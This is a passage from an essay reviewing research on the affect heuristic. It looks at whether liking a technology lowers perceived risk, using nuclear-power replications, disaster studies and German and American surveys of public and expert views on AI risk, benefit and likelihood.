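In all the experiments with texts, participants gave their second ratings straight after reading. The half-hour break in the product study came before the text, so it could help people forget their first answers but could not show whether the effect lasts. None of the researchers retested the same people a week or a month later. The half-point difference in perceived risk might fade as people forget the text, or grow if they keep getting good news, as someone who uses a helpful tool every day might.

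Repeating the same questions may also have influenced the answers. A person who rates nuclear power, reads a paragraph in its favour and then rates it again can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Efendic and colleagues excluded people who guessed the hypothesis, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some people may follow a hint without being able to say what it was.

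Efendic and colleagues point out that people may also take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Someone who reads that nuclear power reduces dependence on imported oil might then give it a lower risk rating just to record a better opinion of it, without believing that an accident is any less likely. In King's dissertation, when people imagined choosing the most exciting rides at an amusement park, the link between liking a ride and thinking it safe was less reliable. This fits the idea that people link liking with low risk mainly where they regard risk as bad.

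Nobody in these experiments stated a probability. We can't convert half a point on a ten-point scale into percentage points, so we can't compare these results with the fall in the programmer's estimate from 20% to 5%. A reader whose risk rating for nuclear power falls from 6 to 5.5 may think that accidents are less likely, that they would do less damage, or that the risk is more worth taking.

Only the first of these would be a change in probability. To detect it, researchers could use the same texts but ask people, before and after they read about the benefits of nuclear power, how likely it is that a reactor accident will kill more than 100 people in the next 20 years.

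## Tests of whether feeling is what links the two judgments

In their replication, Efendic and colleagues did not ask participants how they felt about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. They accept that something other than feeling could explain why a change in one rating led to a change in the other. Yet researchers often cite the inverse relation, and the experiments with one-sided texts, as proof that people base their judgments of risk and benefit on feeling.

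### Five other explanations

Suppose a woman's risk rating for nuclear power falls from 6 to 5.5 after she reads the high-benefit text. At least five things other than the affect heuristic could explain the drop.

A participant may have reported a net balance, subtracting the benefits before answering the question about risk. If people did nothing else, a text about benefits would change their risk and benefit ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions. In the replication, the benefit texts changed risk ratings only about a fifth as much as benefit ratings, so net balances can explain at most part of the link between the two. Having separate groups rate risk and benefit, as Skagerlund and colleagues did, does not prevent such subtraction, because people can subtract benefits even if nobody asks them for a benefit rating.

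The respondent may instead take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Rating scales can hardly distinguish this from the affect heuristic, since in both cases one overall opinion determines both answers. Asking her how many people nuclear accidents will kill could separate the two explanations. Her estimate should fall if she is using the affect heuristic, and stay the same if the result comes only from how she reads the words.

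She may also have inferred that nuclear power is safe, because engineers and regulators must have dealt with its main dangers if so much of the country depends on it. If so, a benefit text should lower risk ratings most when it describes a technology in wide use, and hardly at all when nobody has used the technology yet. The same kind of reasoning does not explain why the high-risk texts lowered benefit ratings, since people would probably have given up a technology that was both dangerous and of little use.

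Trust could affect both ratings. A company that reliably supplies electricity seems competent, and a reader who trusts it may believe its claims about both safety and output. Information about risk could also affect perceived benefit through trust. The low-risk text on nuclear power mentions federal regulators at every plant, which could make the whole industry look well run. If trust explains the link, the link should be weaker when the people who control the danger did nothing to produce the benefit, for example when a power company gets cheap fuel by luck. Efendic and colleagues did not measure trust.

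Finally, the text may have changed which examples came to the reader's mind. After reading about working power stations, she may think of fewer accidents when she rates the risk. If so, the effect should disappear when people list accidents just before they answer. This explanation fits the finding that the low-benefit texts, which contained no accidents for readers to remember, did not raise perceived risk. The affect heuristic does not easily explain that finding. It is less clear why examples of accidents should lower people's ratings of benefit.

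### Studies that changed or measured feeling

Researchers can test the affect heuristic by changing people's feelings and seeing whether their risk judgments change too. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) showed participants photographs of houses in a flooded region. These participants then judged the risk of flooding to be greater than a control group did.

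The photographs probably made people feel worse, but they also supplied vivid examples of floods. Keller and colleagues note that feeling can make a risk easier to bring to mind, so the effects of feeling and ease of recall are hard to separate. The experiment supports the claim that feeling can raise perceived risk, but it could not test whether feeling links risk to benefit, because flooding has no obvious benefit.

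In the same paper, people who received information about flood risk over a long period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than people who received it for a single year. A 1% chance of a flood each year amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, if the years are independent. Both figures describe the same risk, but a person could find the second much more alarming, so risk ratings may differ even when the underlying probability is the same.

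In *The affect heuristic, mortality salience, and risk*, Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic (2014) surveyed a representative sample of 733 Swedes in the months after the December 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed several hundred Swedish tourists. Respondents rated their own feelings and both the risks and the benefits of everyday activities. Their feelings were linked to higher perceived risk and to a stronger correlation between risk and benefit ratings.

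In the survey, people reported the feelings they already had, although Efendic and colleagues describe this work as manipulating negative mood. Those who felt worse may have differed in other ways, such as being more anxious in general or following the news more closely. The pattern also did not hold in some areas of life, where goals that the disaster had brought to mind predicted the ratings.

The same researchers had changed feeling directly in an earlier study of Swedish students, *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster* (Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic, 2008). Some students wrote down the first three images that came to mind for the word "tsunami", and others did the same for "round". In the first experiment, with 105 students, those who thought about the tsunami reported a much worse mood (−1.11 compared with 0.67 on a scale from −4 to +4). They also saw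 their future as shorter and less full of opportunity. In a second experiment, with 125 students, thinking about the tsunami had a similar effect on how risky students thought various future events were.

A tsunami has almost no bearing on most of the other risks in a Gothenburg student's life, so this is fairly good evidence that a feeling can affect unrelated risk judgments. It is weaker evidence about the inverse relation, because the researchers did not test whether the reminder also lowered perceived benefits. The mood was also incidental, whereas the texts on nuclear power would have produced integral feelings, about nuclear power itself, which people have more reason to trust.

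Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and nature-caused hazards*, studied people's existing feelings about a technology by attributing the same harm to either nuclear or solar power. According to Efendic and colleagues, people judged nuclear power more negatively because they had more negative feelings about it. This suggests that existing feelings affect how people interpret new information.

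But people also hold different beliefs about nuclear and solar power. Someone who thinks a nuclear accident could kill thousands may treat a small one as a warning, while the same harm from solar panels may be close to the worst they can do. That belief could give the person a good reason both to judge nuclear power more harshly and to dislike it. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a study of attitudes to climate change, observes that much research assumes that feeling drives perceived risk and not the other way round.

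### Feeling compared with remembered examples

Most hazards that people dread also come with bad memories, so researchers have to measure or change dread and memory separately. In *How Do People Judge Risks*, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested which of the two better predicts people's judgments. In their first study, 33 students at the University of Basel saw pairs drawn from 24 types of cancer and judged which one kills more people each year in Switzerland. The students also reported how many people they knew who had died of each cancer. To measure dread, the researchers had them rate each cancer on 12 characteristics, such as how much people can control it.

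In pairs where the two cancers differed on both measures, the number of remembered deaths predicted 74% of the students' choices. The dread score predicted 54%, little better than chance. But when students said how much the government should spend to prevent one death from each cancer, the two measures predicted their answers about equally well (60% and 62%).

The second study covered 41 causes of death, from lightning to heart disease, and added a simple question about how much dread each one evoked. Among students who judged which cause kills more people, remembered deaths predicted 82% of choices and the dread question 77%. Another group judged which cause carried "a higher risk of dying from it". For this group, the best measure of dread predicted 77% of choices, about as many as remembered deaths (79%).

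So feeling may influence answers about "risk" more than estimates of how often something happens. If that holds for AI, liking a tool could lower someone's risk rating without lowering their catastrophe estimate by much. The evidence is thin, because remembered deaths had only a small lead over feeling to begin with, and Pachur and colleagues did not directly test whether that lead was smaller in the group that judged risk.

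Pachur and colleagues compared several models of the students' choices about death tolls. The model that best described 35% of the students was one in which people rely first on remembered deaths and turn to dread only if those do not settle the choice. A model in which people add the two together was best for another 32%. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so feeling may have more influence on judgments of AI risk.

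Pachur and colleagues measured memories and feelings but did not try to change them. Emir Efendić, a lead author on the replication, tried to change both in an experiment with 143 Americans, reported in *How do People Judge Risk?* (2021). The experiment covered 11 causes of death, including breast cancer, car accidents and homicide. For each cause, the computer randomly asked participants to name either two or eight people they knew of who had died that way. It also randomly showed or left out an unpleasant picture, such as a photograph of a car crash. Participants then estimated how many Americans die from that cause each year and said how much public money should go towards saving one person from it.

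When participants were asked to recall eight deaths, their median estimate of the annual toll was 30,000, compared with 25,000 when they were asked to recall two. The median amount of money was also higher, by a quarter. The pictures had no detectable effect on either answer. Efendić concludes that remembered examples may matter more than feeling.

The comparison was uneven, however, because participants already felt bad about cancer and car crashes, and the pictures barely changed that. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), they rated their feelings at 17.4 with a picture and 18.5 without one. A change that small was unlikely to have a large effect on their estimates.

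The memory task also had problems. In 63% of the trials, participants could not think of anyone who had died that way. Asking for eight names may also hint that such deaths are common, which Efendić partly intended. If the hint alone had raised the estimates, it should also have raised them when participants remembered no one, but Efendić found no significant effect in those trials. This suggests that memory raised the estimates rather than the hint, although an analysis of only part of the data could easily miss a small effect. Pictures had no significant effect in those trials either, so the experiment does not support the idea that people rely on feeling when they can't think of examples.

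Efendić also tested whether memory affects people's estimates through feeling. People who remembered more deaths felt worse, and people who felt worse gave higher estimates. The indirect effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and Efendić says it needs confirmation. If the effect is real, remembered examples and the affect heuristic are partly the same explanation, because the examples produce the feeling.

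Some of the students who thought about the tsunami also had to list either two or six other major natural disasters from the past hundred years. Västfjäll and colleagues expected that those who struggled to find six would conclude that such disasters are rare and rely less on their bad feelings. As they expected, students perceived greater risk when examples came to mind easily. Asking for more examples tended to lower perceived risk in this study, but it raised people's estimates in Efendić's experiment. How many examples people find and how easily they find them can evidently have opposite effects, so it is hard to say in advance what the memory explanation predicts.

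Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a hazard that brings back pleasant memories, such as hot weather in Britain. In *Promoting Protection Against a Threat That Evokes Positive Affect*, people who recalled the highest temperature of the past summer felt better about it than people who recalled the most unpleasant temperature. With such a hazard, more examples of extreme heat should raise perceived risk if people judge by examples, but lower it if they judge by feeling.

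### Mood and mediation in the replication

In their replication, Efendic and colleagues also asked the American participants how pleasant and how energetic they felt at the time. Among people in a more pleasant mood, a given change in the rating of risk or benefit came with a larger opposite change in the other. The difference was small, with a regression coefficient of −0.09 (*p* = 0.025), compared with −0.70 for the link between the two ratings.

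Efendic and colleagues suggest that people in a good mood rely more on mental shortcuts, including the affect heuristic. If so, a good mood would strengthen the link between judgments of risk and benefit whichever shortcut produced it. For example, a cheerful participant might be quicker to treat "risky" as another word for "bad", or to judge by the first examples that came to mind. The researchers also measured mood without changing it, so people in a good mood may have differed from the rest in other ways.

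The result also seems to conflict with the Swedish survey, in which negative feelings were associated with a stronger correlation. Perhaps intense feelings, positive or negative, strengthen the link. The replication cannot show whether they do, because few of its participants were in a bad mood.

The other evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Efendic and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. They found that each text changed the attribute it was meant to change, and that this change accounted for a clear indirect effect on the other attribute. For example, the high-benefit text would change perceived benefit, which would then change perceived risk.

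That chain does not include feeling. Readers would also judge risk from benefit if they inferred safety from wide use or subtracted benefits from risks. The analysis could even produce this result if perceived benefit had no influence on perceived risk. Suppose the text makes some readers like nuclear power much more and others only slightly more, and each reader bases both ratings on that liking. The readers whose benefit ratings rise most will then also have the largest falls in their risk ratings. The analysis would show an indirect effect through perceived benefit, although liking caused both changes. Trust could produce the same pattern.

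### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change how people feel about a technology without giving them any facts about it. They would also have to ask about the probability of a specific event, not only about "risk". They could make up a new kind of power plant, so that nobody would have memories or opinions of it. One group would repeatedly see the plant's name next to pleasant pictures unrelated to energy. Another would read about the plant's benefits, and a control group would read something irrelevant.

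The benefit text would come in several versions. In some, the plants have run for decades, and in others nobody has built one yet. Some versions would credit the benefits to the operating company's skill, and others to a lucky discovery of cheap fuel. Half the readers of each version would also see the same three accident reports just before answering. Everyone would then say how much they like the plants, rate their risk from 1 to 10, and estimate the probability of a deadly accident at one of them in the next 20 years.

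| Explanation | Result that would support it | Is a lower probability reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | The pictures alone lower the estimated probability | No, because the pictures contain no evidence about accidents |
| Net balance | The benefit text lowers the risk rating but not the probability, and the pictures change neither | No, only the balance of risk and benefit has changed |
| Meaning of "risky" | The text and the pictures both lower the risk rating, but neither lowers the probability | No, only the person's general opinion has changed |
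| Inferred safety | The text lowers the probability only if the plants have run for decades | Yes, if a long period of use would have revealed the danger |
| Trust | The text lowers the probability only if the company's skill produced the benefit | Yes, if the same skill also prevents accidents |
| Remembered examples | The text lowers the probability, but not among people who have just read the accident reports | No, because forgetting accidents does not make them rarer |

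Several of these processes could operate at once, so the results might be mixed. For example, if the pictures lowered the estimated probability by two percentage points and the benefit text lowered it by five, feeling might account for only part of the text's effect. But the pictures might also produce a weaker feeling than the text does, so the researchers would need to ask people how much they like the plant.

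Remembered examples can be a good guide when they reflect what a person has seen. In the Basel studies, the cause of death with more remembered cases was the deadlier one in 71% of the cancer pairs and 82% of the pairs from the longer list. Dread predicted the deadlier cause no better than chance for cancers, but it was correct for 70% to 77% of the pairs from the longer list, depending on the measure. A text about benefits gives readers no new experience of accidents, so if it only makes accidents harder to remember, readers have no reason to lower their risk estimates.

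That leaves inferred safety and trust as the two explanations that could justify a lower estimate of risk, and both depend on facts about the technology. If millions of people have used a coding tool for years without a serious accident, that is evidence that the tool is safe. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems that nobody has built, because their dangers may not have had a chance to appear. People also need a reason to trust a company on safety because its product is useful. The company may have produced an excellent tool because its engineers are careful, or because it released the tool quickly with little testing. In the second case, someone who knew this might reasonably raise their estimate of the risk.

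## Surveys on AI: benefit, risk and expected likelihood

Participants in the experiments on nuclear power and new products rated risk but did not estimate how likely an accident was. In a survey about AI, researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked people about both risk and likelihood. Their results show how closely people's ratings of risk are related to their beliefs about what will happen.

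### Seventy-one things AI might do

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 adults from an online panel that resembled the German population in age, gender, education and region. Each person rated 15 short statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI will do within ten years. The statements ranged from the fairly ordinary, such as "AI independently drives automobiles", to the speculative, such as "AI destroys humanity". *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) then compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. Both papers have since appeared in journals, as *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (2025) and *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

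The participants answered each question on a six-point scale with labels at the two ends:

| Rating | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected likelihood within ten years | Will not happen | Will happen |
| Risk to the respondent personally | Low risk | High risk |
| Benefit | Useless | Useful |
| Overall value, if the development comes true | Negative | Positive |

The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. They also asked about harm to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they correlated so strongly with the answers about personal risk (*r* = 0.93).

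Participants took a median of 9.8 minutes to give 75 ratings and answer questions about their personality and background, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. The Australian students who rated hazards under time pressure took about four seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their survey probably recorded quick emotional reactions more than careful forecasts. It is therefore reasonable to look for the affect heuristic in these data, but they are a poor guide to what the same people would say after thinking at length.

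Opinions may also have changed since the researchers collected the answers in 2023, during a surge of news coverage about language models, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

### Risk and benefit

People who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk. The correlation across people was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (−0.67 to −0.60 for the public, −0.45 to −0.12 for the experts), so the difference is probably real.

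These correlations use each person's average over 15 scenarios, so they describe attitudes to AI in general, not to any one development. The random draw of scenarios may have strengthened them a little. Someone who drew warfare, surveillance and criminal misuse would give higher risk ratings and lower benefit ratings than someone who drew medical diagnosis and care for the elderly, even if both had the same attitude to AI.

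The weaker correlation among experts fits the idea that people who know a subject well rely less on a general feeling about it. But the two groups also differed in other ways. The experts had a median age of about 37, compared with 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 experts were men. The experts answered in English and the public in German. The researchers contacted about 450 academics through their own networks and published email addresses, and those who answered may not be typical.

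The correlation across scenarios was −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for the experts. As with the lists of hazards, these correlations are harder to interpret because the scenarios actually differ in risk and benefit.

Petrova writes that both groups showed the affect heuristic, but the survey established only a negative correlation between judgments of risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues suggest a somewhat different cause: people find mixed opinions uncomfortable and adjust the two judgments to make them consistent.

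The question about overall value allows a further check, since it comes close to asking whether a person feels that a development is good or bad. If one overall feeling produces both the risk rating and the benefit rating, the two should be unrelated among people who have the same feeling. A partial correlation estimates this remaining relation. With *R* for risk, *B* for benefit and *V* for value, it is

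(*r*<sub>RB</sub> − *r*<sub>RV</sub> × *r*<sub>BV</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>RV</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>BV</sub>²)).

Among the public, Brauner and colleagues report correlations of −0.639 between risk and benefit, −0.749 between risk and value, and 0.869 between benefit and value. Controlling for value, the partial correlation between risk and benefit calculated from these figures is 0.04, so the original relationship almost disappears. The experts' correlations (−0.295, −0.418 and 0.712, in the same order) give a partial correlation of 0.00.

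The affect heuristic predicts this result, but other processes could produce it too. People might judge risk and benefit first and work out the overall value from them. If two people then arrive at the same value but one sees more risk, that person must also see more benefit. This would push the partial correlation upwards from −0.64, and it could end up near zero by coincidence. A coincidence in both groups is less likely, so the result slightly favours a common source for the two judgments. That source could be a feeling about AI, but it could also be trust or the way people read the word "risky".

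For the public, the same calculation across scenarios gives a very different result, +0.78. Of two developments that people value equally, they therefore tend to judge the riskier one more useful. That looks more like weighing advantages against dangers, and people may well do this when they compare uses of AI, even if a general attitude explains most of the differences between people.

Across people, perceived benefit predicted overall value about three times as strongly as perceived risk among experts, and about twice as strongly among the public. The three-to-one ratio compares experts with each other, not tools, so it doesn't support Petrova's conclusion that a high risk hardly reduced an expert's enthusiasm for a useful tool. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios, they found that experts valued riskier ones less, to about the same degree as the public did (coefficients of −0.48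 and −0.50).

### Expected likelihood

Ratings of AI's risk were not closely related to expected likelihood, which suggests that they don't mainly reflect how probable people think AI's effects are.

| Correlation of expected likelihood with | Public, across people | Experts, across people | Public, across scenarios | Experts, across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
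| Benefit | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Overall value | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Among the public, differences in average risk ratings account for only about 4% of the variation in average expected likelihood (0.21 squared). The relation with benefit is weaker, and overall value is almost unrelated to likelihood. The correlations with risk and benefit are both positive, so people who rated the developments as more likely saw slightly more risk in AI and also slightly more benefit. They seem to expect AI to have large effects, both good and bad, much as Ben did with nuclear power in the earlier example.

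So we can't treat a risk rating as a rough measure of probability. In the experiments, reading about the benefits of nuclear power lowered people's risk ratings by about half a point. If risk and likelihood are as loosely related as they appear in the German survey, readers might rate the risk lower without changing how likely they think an accident is. The same could be true of the programmer and AI.

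Feelings may still influence probability judgments despite the weak correlations, because each person's average likelihood combines ratings of good and bad developments. For example, two people might rate the likelihood of two statements, "AI improves our health" and "AI destroys humanity". One likes AI and rates the first +60 and the second −100. The other dislikes AI and rates both −20. As the affect heuristic predicts, the person who likes AI considers the good outcome more likely and the bad outcome less likely than the other person does. These differences cancel out when the ratings are averaged, so both people have an average of −20.

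In the actual survey, the cancellation would be incomplete. The public gave 55 of the 71 scenarios a negative overall value and 16 a positive one. If people who dislike AI think bad developments are more likely and good ones less likely, their average likelihood rating should be somewhat higher, because they saw more bad scenarios than good ones. Overall value and likelihood would then be negatively correlated, but the correlation was 0.04. Feelings may have little effect on expected likelihood, or people who like AI may also have a higher opinion of what it can do, which would raise their estimates for every scenario and hide the effect. We cannot tell from the averages which explanation is right.

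The experts' average likelihood rose with overall value (0.39), so those who expected more from AI also thought better of it. The same two readings are possible here, since an expert might like AI because it is powerful or consider it powerful because they like it. Neither reading implies that the expert thinks a catastrophe more or less likely than colleagues do.

A better test would use a single bad scenario. Researchers could take everyone who rated "AI destroys humanity", calculate how positively each person valued their other 14 scenarios, and check whether those with a better opinion of AI rated this one less likely. Since each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, about 230 members of the public should have rated it, enough to detect a correlation of around 0.2. Brauner and colleagues have made the raw data public, so the test wouldn't require a new survey. Even a clear negative correlation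 would not establish that people's opinion of AI affects their likelihood ratings, since expecting AI to destroy humanity could also make them dislike it.

### "AI destroys humanity"

On average, the public rated the likelihood of the destruction of humanity within ten years at −20, half a step below the middle of the scale, and the experts rated it at −76. These ratings are not probabilities, but if "will not happen" meant 0%, "will happen" meant 100% and the steps between them were equal, the public's answer would correspond to 40% and the experts' to 12%.

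We shouldn't read the answers that way. On such a scale, the lowest answer would be 0% and the next 20%, so a person who believed the chance was 2% couldn't report that belief accurately. People who carelessly tick boxes at random also pull the average towards the middle, which means upwards for an unlikely event like this one. The survey is thus insensitive to the changes that matter most in a catastrophe estimate. If the programmer had used this scale in January and April, the fall in her estimate from 20% to 5% might have moved her answer by one step or not at all.

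The public rated the destruction of humanity at only 42 for personal risk, lower than 27 of the other 70 scenarios. Scenarios rated riskier included AI that watches over our private lives (67), decides on hiring and dismissals (58), independently writes news (50) and decides on medical treatments (46). The experts rated extinction at 31 and criminal misuse at 78. Roughly 230 members of the public but only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so small differences between scenarios mean little, especially among the experts. However, a gap of 25 points or more in the public's ratings is too large to be chance.

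Nobody can think that being killed is a smaller harm than having an AI reject one's job application. Some respondents may have lowered their risk rating because they think AI will probably not destroy humanity, so their rating combines severity and probability. Others may have answered from a general dislike of machines that make decisions about people, which the hiring scenario brings to mind more vividly than a sentence about the end of the world. In either case, a researcher could not tell from the risk rating how likely a respondent thinks a catastrophe is.

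### What experts and the public expect

On average, the experts valued the scenarios less negatively than the public did (−4 versus −20) and rated them less risky (19 versus 35), more useful (15 versus −5) and more likely (25 versus 13). Both groups judged the same 71 scenarios, so we can compare the groups on each one and avoid averaging good scenarios with bad ones.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public |
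|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 69 | 20 |
| makes our society more sustainable | 32 | −3 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 87 | 39 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 |
| knows my secrets | 53 | 18 |
| is influenced by an elite | 52 | 28 |

The first five rows fit the affect heuristic. The experts view AI more favorably than the public does, and they consider its good effects more likely and its most catastrophic effects less likely. Averages over all the scenarios also fit, because the experts' likelihood estimates exceeded the public's by more for developments that the public valued positively. For those 16 developments, the mean likelihood was 46 among experts and 19 among the public, compared with 19 and 11 for the other 55.

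The last three rows do not fit the idea that a warm feeling about AI drove the experts' expectations, because such a feeling should have lowered their likelihood ratings here too. The experts disliked AI that favours certain groups even more than the public did, yet thought it far more likely. They were also nearly certain that criminals will misuse AI, rating its likelihood at 90.5, although they rated it as the least valuable scenario.

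The experts' knowledge of existing AI is a simpler explanation for the whole table. By 2023, researchers had documented biased algorithms and AI-assisted fraud, and they had working systems for medical diagnosis, but nobody had observed an AI system escape human control and take over. An expert who judged each development by how close it already was would give roughly these answers. The experts could still be wrong about extinction, which depends on systems that nobody has built. Brauner and colleagues warn against giving the likelihood ratings too much weight, since experts forecast such developments only slightly better than other people.

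The ten-year limit also matters, because an academic could consider human extinction by 2033 nearly impossible and still think it has a 5% chance of happening this century. The AI Impacts survey of researchers set no such limit, so its median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, do not contradict the very low likelihood that the Aachen experts gave.

Other studies have found similar gaps between groups. Pew Research Center surveys, described in an article in Communications of the ACM, found stark contrasts between AI experts and the American public. Brauner (2024) ran a small comparison of 52 people in Germany and 60 in China using the same 71 scenarios, and found the Germans more cautious and the Chinese participants more optimistic about what AI will do for society. In both comparisons, the groups differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much of the gap comes from feelings.

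### Familiarity with AI and different images of it

Brauner and colleagues measured AI readiness, roughly how well people say they understand AI and can work with it. People with higher scores saw more benefit (*r* = 0.27) and less risk (*r* = −0.18), but their average expected likelihood was hardly higher (*r* = 0.09). Older people saw more risk and less benefit, but age was unrelated to expected likelihood.

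All of these relations are weak. Age, gender, AI readiness and a general readiness to use technology together explained about 6% of the variation in perceived risk. Results from other studies also differ in direction. Brauner and colleagues cite a review by Krieger and colleagues (2024) in which familiarity and trust were associated with lower perceived risk, but their later paper cites a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. People who know more about a system may not enjoy it more, since they may also know more about its faults.

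The inverse relation appears in other surveys on AI. Brauner and colleagues report that in a study by Alessandro Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024), people saw less social value in AI applications they considered riskier, and judged medical applications particularly risky. By contrast, the German public rated medical diagnosis among the most useful things AI could do and only moderately high in risk. People's answers may depend a good deal on whether a question brings to mind a doctor using a tool or a machine replacing the doctor.

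Whether the programmer's pleasure in a coding tool would spread to her view of future systems depends on whether she has one mental image of AI or several. According to Petrova, an exploratory analysis in the 2026 article divided the 71 scenarios into two main groups. One contained supportive systems such as health monitors, which experts and the public generally approved of. The other contained autonomous systems that make political decisions or determine warfare. *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), a representative survey by acatech, the German academy of engineering, likewise found that Germans accept AI as a tool but not as an authority that makes decisions.

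If people keep these images apart, a good experience with a tool may do little to reassure them about autonomous systems. The German figures are consistent with this. The public gave AI "as a helper in my tasks" a positive value (+18) and almost neutral risk (2), but gave AI that humans can no longer control a value of −46 and a risk of 57. However, these averages show only that people on the whole prefer helpers to uncontrollable machines. The people who like the helper most could still be the least afraid of losing control. A coding tool that plans its own work and runs for hours unsupervised belongs partly to both groups, so the line between them may be harder to draw now than in 2023.

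### Hope and fear in the same person

People can see an AI development as both risky and beneficial even when the two ratings are negatively correlated. In the German survey, the public rated 29 of the 71 developments above the middle of the scale for both risk and benefit. Self-driving cars scored 36 for risk and 22 for benefit, and AI that learns faster than humans scored 35 and 22. Brauner and colleagues also point out that it is reasonable to regard a powerful technology as both very useful and very dangerous.

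Those figures are averages, so they could come from a divided public as easily as from individuals who see both high risk and high benefit. If half the respondents considered self-driving cars dangerous and useless, and the other half considered them safe and extremely useful, average risk and average benefit could both be above the midpoint even though nobody rated both high.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group, or about a third of all respondents, still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more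 likely, 59% gave the extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

These researchers could view AI's future favourably and still assign a substantial probability to catastrophe. An optimist could have given 70% to good outcomes, 10% to neutral ones and 20% to extremely bad ones. The programmer's January estimate for extremely bad outcomes was also 20%, and her enthusiasm in April would not by itself have required her to lower it.

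We can't tell from these answers whether liking AI lowers estimates of extinction. The other 52% of the optimists gave the worst outcome less than 5%, and some of them may have done so because of how they feel about AI. But comparing optimists with pessimists on this question would prove little, because each respondent's five probabilities have to add up to 100%. A researcher who gives 95% to good outcomes has at most 5% left for extinction, whatever the reason for the 95%. To look for an effect of feeling, AI Impacts would have to ask respondents separately how much they like AI or enjoy using it, and compare those answers with their estimates of extinction.

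## Experiments and repeated surveys on AI: do good news and use lower perceived risk?

People in the German survey answered only once, so it could not show whether anyone's view of AI changed. Other researchers have given people new information about AI, given them experience with it, or surveyed the same people more than once, but few asked about catastrophe.

### Headlines about threats, harms and benefits

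*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about the harms AI already causes, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content but not in style.

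Hoes and Gilardi studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and found no consistent sign that it does. The affect heuristic predicts that people who read about AI's benefits would rate a catastrophe as less likely than the control group would. The article gives no estimate of this difference, so it is not evidence for or against the prediction. Their data are public, so other researchers could calculate it.

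The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, is best suited to this. Participants rated on ten-point scales how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant each would be if it happened. They also rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or "be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi thought this last question might mix up likelihood and impact. None of these answers is a probability, though the likelihood rating is closer to a catastrophe estimate than an answer about "risk" is.

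Reading five headlines about threats to humanity made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing such a disaster. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On the ten-point scale in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

An effect of good news may also be hard to detect. The reported *p*-value for the rise of 0.31 implies a standard error of about 0.15. If the comparison between the benefit group and the control group is about as precise, a drop of 0.62 points, the size Efendic and colleagues found after texts on the benefits of nuclear power and other technologies, would be easy to detect. But the headlines may be weaker than those texts. If the good news raised benefit ratings by 0.31 points and, as in the replication, about a fifth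 of the effect carried over to the other rating, ratings of catastrophe would fall by 0.06 points. Even an experiment of this size would probably miss a drop that small.

A bad feeling about AI prompted by one danger might also raise people's ratings of other dangers. In the first experiment, people who read about threats to humanity rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms on the five-point scale. The third experiment gave only weak support for this (0.12 points, not significant after correction). The second experiment included a question about feelings toward AI, so its data might show whether people whose feelings changed most also changed their other ratings most.

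### Other texts about AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts about catastrophe estimates and randomly assigned each of them one of four passages to read. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline. The survey can compare the effects of the warnings, but it can't test the effect of good news about benefits, because none of the passages described how AI might help people.

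*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* tested whether information about a risk of AI tools changes parents' demand for them. Of 993 parents, 482 read that unrestricted AI tools erode children's quantitative skills. On average, these parents had believed that such tools improve the skills. Afterwards they believed the opposite, and their beliefs differed from the control group's by 0.43 standard deviations. They were still willing to pay about as much for AI tools as before (*p* = 0.747), but they supported collective restrictions more.

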